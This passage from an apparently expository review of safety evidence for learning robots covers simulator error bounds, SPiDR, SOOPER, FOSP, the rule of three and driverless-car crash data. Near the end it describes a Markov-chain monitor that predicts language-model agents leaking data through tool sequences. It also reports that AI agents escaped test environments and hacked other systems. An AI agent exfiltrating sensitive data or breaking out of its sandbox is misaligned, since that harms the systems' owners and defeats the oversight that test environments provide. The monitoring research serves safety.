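Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is within e of the true one. (This largest gap is called the total variation distance.) Imagine a simulated robot and a real one following the same policy side by side, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. At each step they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − e, so they are still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Only if they separate can one of them reach an unsafe state while the other avoids it. The simulated danger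 therefore differs from the real danger by at most

1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H · e.

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the difference can be as large as 0.095. A policy that falls on 0.5% of simulated trips could then fall on 10% of real ones. To hold the difference to 0.001, e must be about 0.00001, which is too small to check by repeating steps on the real floor.

The worst case is when the simulator leaves out a hazard. In the two-lane example, a robot that always goes slow in the middle lane M never falls. If every real step there carried a 0.001 risk of a fall, the robot would fall on 9.5% of its 100-step trips.

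Other errors of the same size do much less harm. Under the policy "fast in M, slow in L", the robot falls on about 28% of trips. If the true risk of a slow step in the ledge lane L is 0.011 instead of 0.01, that figure rises by 2.4 percentage points, because the robot spends only a third of its steps in L. If the true probability of a skid from M is 0.501 instead of 0.5, the figure rises by only 0.03 points, because L is only slightly more dangerous than M. The effect of an error depends on how often the robot takes the affected step and on how much the danger differs between the states that the simulator mixes up. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, although a policy trained for reward tends to favor places where the simulator underestimates the danger.

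### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound that takes account of where the policy goes. The real discounted cost of a policy is at most its simulated cost plus

γ · L · D / (1 − γ).

D is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, over the steps the policy takes in simulation. L limits how fast the expected future cost can change between nearby states. A millimeter error therefore adds less to the bound than a meter error. Like ActSafe's smoothness assumption, this approach breaks down at a ledge, where L may be so large that the bound is useless.

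They also give an example in which an arbitrarily small simulator error makes the policy break the limit. In the simulator, the more rewarding of two actions leads to a costly state with probability 0.5 + ε, which is exactly what the limit allows. The true probability is 0.5 + 2ε, so the policy breaks the limit because it has left no room for error. The usual remedy, *domain randomization*, trains the policy on many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction or motor strengths. It doesn't help in this example because every version errs in the same direction.

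SPiDR adds a penalty to the safety cost of each step. The penalty is λ times the variance of the next state across several versions of the simulator, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which their predictions differ. The theorem guarantees safety if the penalty is always at least as large as the true gap between simulator and reality requires, but nobody can verify this from simulation alone. The penalty can be too small when the versions make similar but wrong predictions, as networks trained on the same data can.

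As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten trials per policy. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit on both robots and also earned more reward on the car, where the other policies drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier robust method run with its default settings, fell in 88% of trials.

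Training on a wider range of simulators doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues quadrupled the range of throttle settings, and domain randomization still broke the limit.

SPiDR is meant to be safe the first time a policy runs on the robot, but its recommended way of choosing λ requires tests on the robot. The designer starts with a large λ and lowers it until the real cost comes close to the limit. This order is sensible because the first policies are the most cautious, but the tuning runs still expose the robot to risk.

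### SOOPER: learning on the robot with a cautious fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the robot keep learning after it leaves the simulator. Their method, SOOPER, needs a cautious policy, called the *prior*, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. It then works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the available data to predict the next state. Where they disagree, count the model as uncertain.
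2. For each action the learner proposes, estimate the cost of taking it and following the prior afterwards. Add a penalty for every uncertain step along the way.
3. Add the cost already incurred on this trip. If the total reaches the safety limit, take the prior's action instead.
4. After each episode, update the model and train a new policy inside it. The policy earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which makes it explore.

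The estimate in the second step is a threat function that uses the prior as its baseline and includes an allowance for model error. SOOPER compares each threat with the part of the limit that the robot hasn't used yet, rather than with a fixed number such as b/H.

During training in the model, a simulated run ends when the third step would call in the prior. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there, so it learns to avoid needing the prior whenever it can safely earn more by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks.

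Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER has no separate exploration phase in which the agent ignores reward. This lets Wendl and colleagues bound the total reward lost during learning. Over N episodes it grows no faster than about

Γ^(7/2) · log N · √N,

where Γ measures how much N episodes can reveal about the robot's motion. The average loss per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7).

Under the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, a known bound on their complexity, and error bars that contain the truth. The prior must also be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from *every* state. This condition is hard for a policy trained on ordinary trips to meet, because the learner may hand over control in a state the prior has never visited.

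The rule in the third step works if outcomes aren't random. The predicted total is then never too low, so the prior can still finish the trip within the limit after every allowed action.

With random outcomes, however, the rule doesn't guarantee the limit. The two-lane robot shows this when it has a perfectly known model, slow driving as the prior and a limit of 0.01. A fast step in M has a threat of 0.005, so the rule allows it. If the robot gets back to M unharmed, it has used up none of the limit and may go fast again. It therefore follows "fast in M, slow in L", which has a 28% risk of a fall per trip. In the theorem's discounted terms, with γ = 0.99 and no end to the trip, the expected cost is about 0.25. The same thing can happen with Gaussian noise, which this example doesn't have, when the noise occasionally pushes a robot into a costly area.

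The rule counts accidents against the robot, but not risks that happened to turn out well. Counting 0.005 against it for every fast step in M, whether or not the robot skidded, would stop the robot after two such steps and keep the danger within 1%.

The evidence for SOOPER's safety therefore rests more on its experiments. Wendl and colleagues trained priors with SPiDR in altered versions of five simulated tasks, then continued learning in the originals. They ran each task with five random seeds and averaged costs over 128 trajectories at a time. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. The limits were fairly loose, at 100 units of cost per episode on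 the cart-pole and walking tasks.

The prior helped with learning as well as safety. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the one the prior was trained on, agents that learned from scratch made little progress in 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

In the hardware test, a race car controlled 60 times a second had to reach a goal behind three tires. Delays in the motors and the motion-capture system made the car harder to control. Across five runs of about 100 rounds each, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The average cost also stayed within the limit in a second experiment with five runs, where the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving.

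The car could hit a tire and still count as "safe", because the cost of touching one grew with the car's kinetic energy and a gentle bump added little. One bad run can also go unnoticed in an average over five. Wendl and colleagues don't report how often the car hit a tire or how often a person had to step in.

### Shrinking the forbidden region as the robot learns

When a designer knows what kind of error the simulator makes, the robot can correct it directly. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, consider a robot whose physical parameters are uncertain, such as an arm holding an object of unknown weight. Before deployment, they train a safety policy that takes the weight as an input. The robot then repeats three steps:

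1. For every plausible weight, simulate the safety policy from the current state and record how close the robot comes to an obstacle.
2. If even the closest approach leaves enough room, allow any action. Otherwise, follow the safety policy.
3. Use the observed motion to narrow the range of plausible weights.

The *safe set* consists of the states that pass this test. It starts small and grows as the range narrows. Shih and colleagues prove that the test never overestimates the room available if the true value is among a finite list of candidates. Unlike a threat function, which evaluates the proposed action, the test evaluates the current state, so the required room must be large enough to absorb one step in any direction.

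A simulated car needed both the cautious start and the updates. Its true speed was 2.0 meters per second, but the initial estimate was 1.8. When the car used only this estimate, it turned too late and hit an obstacle. When it allowed for speeds from 1.2 to 2.4 without ever narrowing the range, it avoided the obstacle but swerved so early that it missed the goal. With updates, it reached the goal safely.

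Shih and colleagues also ran 200 simulated trials for each of several robots and settings. At the larger of two levels of uncertainty, a two-link arm that started close to an obstacle avoided a collision in 99.5% of trials with updates and 85% without. For a three-link arm, the figures were 39.5% and 27.5%. The updates made little difference from random starting positions, which were rarely dangerous. In a separate experiment with 100 runs, an arm learning to reach a goal collided in 4% of runs with the safety test and 21% without it.

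Shih and colleagues ran no trials on a physical robot, and their method could be too slow for one. Recomputing the safety value took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds per step, and SOOPER's race car would have taken 15 actions in 0.25 seconds. Shih and colleagues also point out that real arms have sources of error that the method doesn't model, such as friction that varies with position.

### Fine-tuning a robot arm from camera images

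*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses no simulator and starts from data recorded on the robot itself. People steered a Franka arm through 200 attempts to reach a target without touching obstacles, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of those attempts. From camera images and the arm's position, the method learns to predict what happens next and to estimate the probability that the current policy will lead to a collision. Training favors actions with high reward when that probability is low and actions with low cost when it is high.

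The original policy then stays fixed while a second policy learns on the robot. At each step both propose an action, and the method chooses between them at random, favoring the one with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. Unlike SOOPER's rule, this doesn't block dangerous actions. With the formula and temperature setting as printed, the method would choose the favored action at most about 55% of the time.

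Cao and colleagues tested the arm 20 times on each of three tasks that weren't in the data. One task had differently shaped obstacles, one had a new target and one had an additional obstacle.

| Task | Collisions before fine-tuning | Collisions during | Collisions after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
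| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Over the three tasks, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 10 to 4 on the first task alone could be due to chance. The arm collided in at least 40% of trials while it was learning and in nearly a quarter of tests afterwards, although an appendix describes the method as learning with "zero constraint violations".

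The method looked much safer in simulation than on the physical arm. On five simulated navigation tasks, its average cost after fine-tuning was 0.54 per episode, about half that of the closest competing method. These tasks differed from the arm's, so comparing the results doesn't measure the simulator's error, but the low simulated costs would have been a poor guide to the arm's collision rate.

People steered the arm for the recorded data and determined by hand when it had reached the target or hit an obstacle. A robot learning without supervision would need a reliable way to detect both events.

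### What a handful of real trials can reveal

| Study | Real trials | Failures | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, race car | 5 per policy | Cost within the limit | Real tests to choose λ |
| As and colleagues, Go1 | 10 per policy | No falls; cost within the limit | Real tests to choose λ |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car | 10 runs in two experiments | Average cost within the limit; no collision count | Interventions not reported |
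| Cao and colleagues, Franka arm | 20 tests on each of 3 tasks | 32 collisions in 60 tests before fine-tuning, 14 in 60 after | Steering for 200 recordings; manual detection of success and collisions |
| Shih and colleagues | None | – | – |

Robot experiments can expose errors that nobody thought to put into a simulator. In the clearest case, policies trained with domain randomization met the limit in simulation but failed on both the car and the Go1. A few trials are enough to detect such frequent failures, since a policy that falls on 88% of its trips has less than one chance in a billion of completing ten in a row.

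The same ten trials provide little evidence about rare failures, since ten trips without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26%. None of these experiments could distinguish a policy that meets a 1% limit on falls from one that exceeds it several times over.

Repeating an experiment with five random seeds doesn't fill this gap, because the seeds vary the training but not the robot, the floor or the wear on the tires. The failures in these tests, such as a small car hitting a tire or an arm touching a block, also did little damage, so researchers could let the robots fail in ways that a warehouse couldn't accept.

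## Operating records of deployed systems

Deployed systems can provide millions of trials where a laboratory provides ten, but whether that is enough depends on how rare the harm has to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of all other trials. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out every p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest p it leaves open satisfies

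(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

p ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. (The 1/μ in the simulator bound for constraints that must hold with certainty comes from the same expression.)

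A system that meets the target will still often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same bound.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same, but every update to a learning system produces a new policy. Suppose a robot makes 3,000 clean trips under ten software versions, with 300 trips each. The 3,000 trips support a bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate of the ten versions, but the newest version has made only 300 trips, which support a bound of 1%.

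The surroundings have to stay the same too. If one day in ten is wet and the robot makes all 3,000 trips over ten days, there is a 35% chance that every trip is on a dry floor and the record contains no information about wet floors.

### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

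3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and Kalra and Paddock expected some. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. They concluded that developers can't establish safety from deaths by test-driving before release. More common harms take far fewer miles to measure. For reported crashes, the 275 million miles falls to 1.6 million, and the 11 billion falls to 65 million.

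Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND test, but the record doesn't pass because the test also requires that there be no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and it says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

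### Crash rates of driverless fleets

The data are much better for less severe crashes. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries than human drivers in the same places. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

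*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. A ratio of 1 in the table means Waymo's vehicles and human drivers had the same crash rate per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate as a ratio of the human rate | 95% interval |
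|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Waymo car ran into the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |

The precision of a crash rate depends more on the number of crashes than on the number of miles. With x crashes, the rate is uncertain by roughly 1.96/√x of its value, or about 25% for 64 crashes. The three crashes with cyclists are compatible with a rate well below the human rate and with one more than three times the human rate.

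The same limit applies to the most serious outcome in Waymo's newer figures. They show 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies three crashes instead of 58. A count of three is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the remaining risk is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

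### What could bias the comparison

Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while operators of driverless cars have had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 incidents, most of them trivial, and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept the 22% where the answer was yes or maybe. The test is subjective, but including the "maybe" cases counts against the driverless cars.

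Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the adjusted rate. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about three quarters.

Empty cars are another source of bias, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all American operators with human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of this gap. Empty cars can't explain the lower number of crashes overall.

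Waymo's crash rate also varied by city. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, where the fleet had only two crashes. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of about 67%, almost the same as the published 68%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result. The time of day might matter more. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, contrasts a Tuesday-morning highway commute with a 2 a.m. drive through downtown nightlife, but Teoh and colleagues had no human mileage by hour to test this.

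Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases in most of its analyses because splitting them would make the estimates less precise. The figures therefore describe an average of past versions, weighted toward recent ones. A new release that is more dangerous than this average could drive millions of miles before the difference became visible in the pooled rate.

### Evidence about systems, not learning methods

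These records reflect the performance of an entire service, including sensors, driving software, remote staff who advise the car in unusual situations, and the company's choice of where to operate. None of the comparisons changes only the learning method, so they can't show whether a danger limit, a penalty or a hand-written rule prevented a crash, and they are not evidence for danger-aware policy construction in particular.

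These records also don't show that driverless cars are safe as a class. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A failure rate that high shows up within a few hundred miles, but failure rates are harder to detect in systems that are already good.

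### Making rare events frequent

A simulator can reduce the number of trials by producing dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality. The tester then corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

weight = real probability of the situation / probability in the test.

Suppose a cart cuts in front of the warehouse robot on one trip in 10,000, and the robot can fall only on those trips. If it falls in 1% of these encounters, its overall risk is one fall per million trips. Estimating that risk to within 20% requires about 96 falls, or 96 million ordinary trips. A simulator that puts a cart in front of the robot on every trip produces 96 falls in about 9,600 trips, and each fall is then weighted by 1/10,000 to estimate the overall risk. Similarly, 300 encounters without a fall support the same upper bound on the overall risk as three million ordinary trips without one.

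Changing the probabilities of many events works less well because the weights multiply. If the simulator doubles the probability of each of 20 events in a run, the run's weight is about one in a million. Other runs can have weights thousands of times larger, so a few of them determine the estimate. It is better to change probabilities only at moments that can lead to a crash and leave everything else at its natural frequency.

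*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* replaces billions of miles of driving with 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, or about half an hour. The method scores each case as a pass or a failure and weights the results to estimate a crash rate per mile. Even if the cases were random draws and a system passed them all, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate per case. Any claim about much rarer crashes depends on the weights and on how well the cases represent real traffic.

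So the method needs far fewer trials, but it requires knowing how often dangerous situations occur. If carts actually cut in on one trip in 1,000, the robot's true risk is ten times the estimate, and more simulated encounters won't reveal the error. The method also can't raise the probability of a hazard that the simulator leaves out. The bound on simulator error still applies, because the simulated robot has to react to the cart as the real one would.

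### Predicting violations by language-model agents

Agents based on language models act by using software tools. An agent can cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look acceptable, such as reading a customer file, summarizing it and emailing the summary outside the company.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimates the danger of such sequences with a small Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The states are five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent's level depends on the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone.

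They ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, then used 285 of the runs to estimate the chain. From the mild level, the agent commits a violation on the next step with probability 0.13, stays at that level with probability 0.74 and moves to the elevated level with probability 0.13. From the elevated level, the next step is a violation with probability 0.07. The danger over two steps from the mild level is therefore

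0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Over five steps it reaches 46%. This is the recursion for a threat function, with the agent's own policy in place of a safe baseline.

From the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% in research and communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging. In the test runs, a monitor with a separate chain for each kind of task caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

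However, the kind of task almost determines the outcome in these data. All 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would catch 97% of all violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The monitor does about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the chain adds much information beyond the kind of task.

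The violation counts may also be too high. The labels record that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it first removed the sensitive parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori's finding that every agent eventually commits a violation follows from how they built the chain. Risk in the chain never falls and can always rise, whereas real agents usually finish their task and stop.

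Violations in these tasks were common enough to measure with a few hundred runs. For rare violations, the rule of three applies again. Even if all 2,375 transitions in the training data had started from the same level, an unseen transition from that level could still have a probability of about 0.13%.

### Test environments that failed to contain agents

A robot that falls in a simulation harms nobody, but a software agent may be able to reach real computers from its test environment. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

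If an agent can reach real systems from inside a simulator, the number of simulated trials affects the amount of harm. Suppose each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a real system. A developer who runs three million trials to show that some other failure occurs less than once per million trials then has a 95% chance of causing at least one breach.
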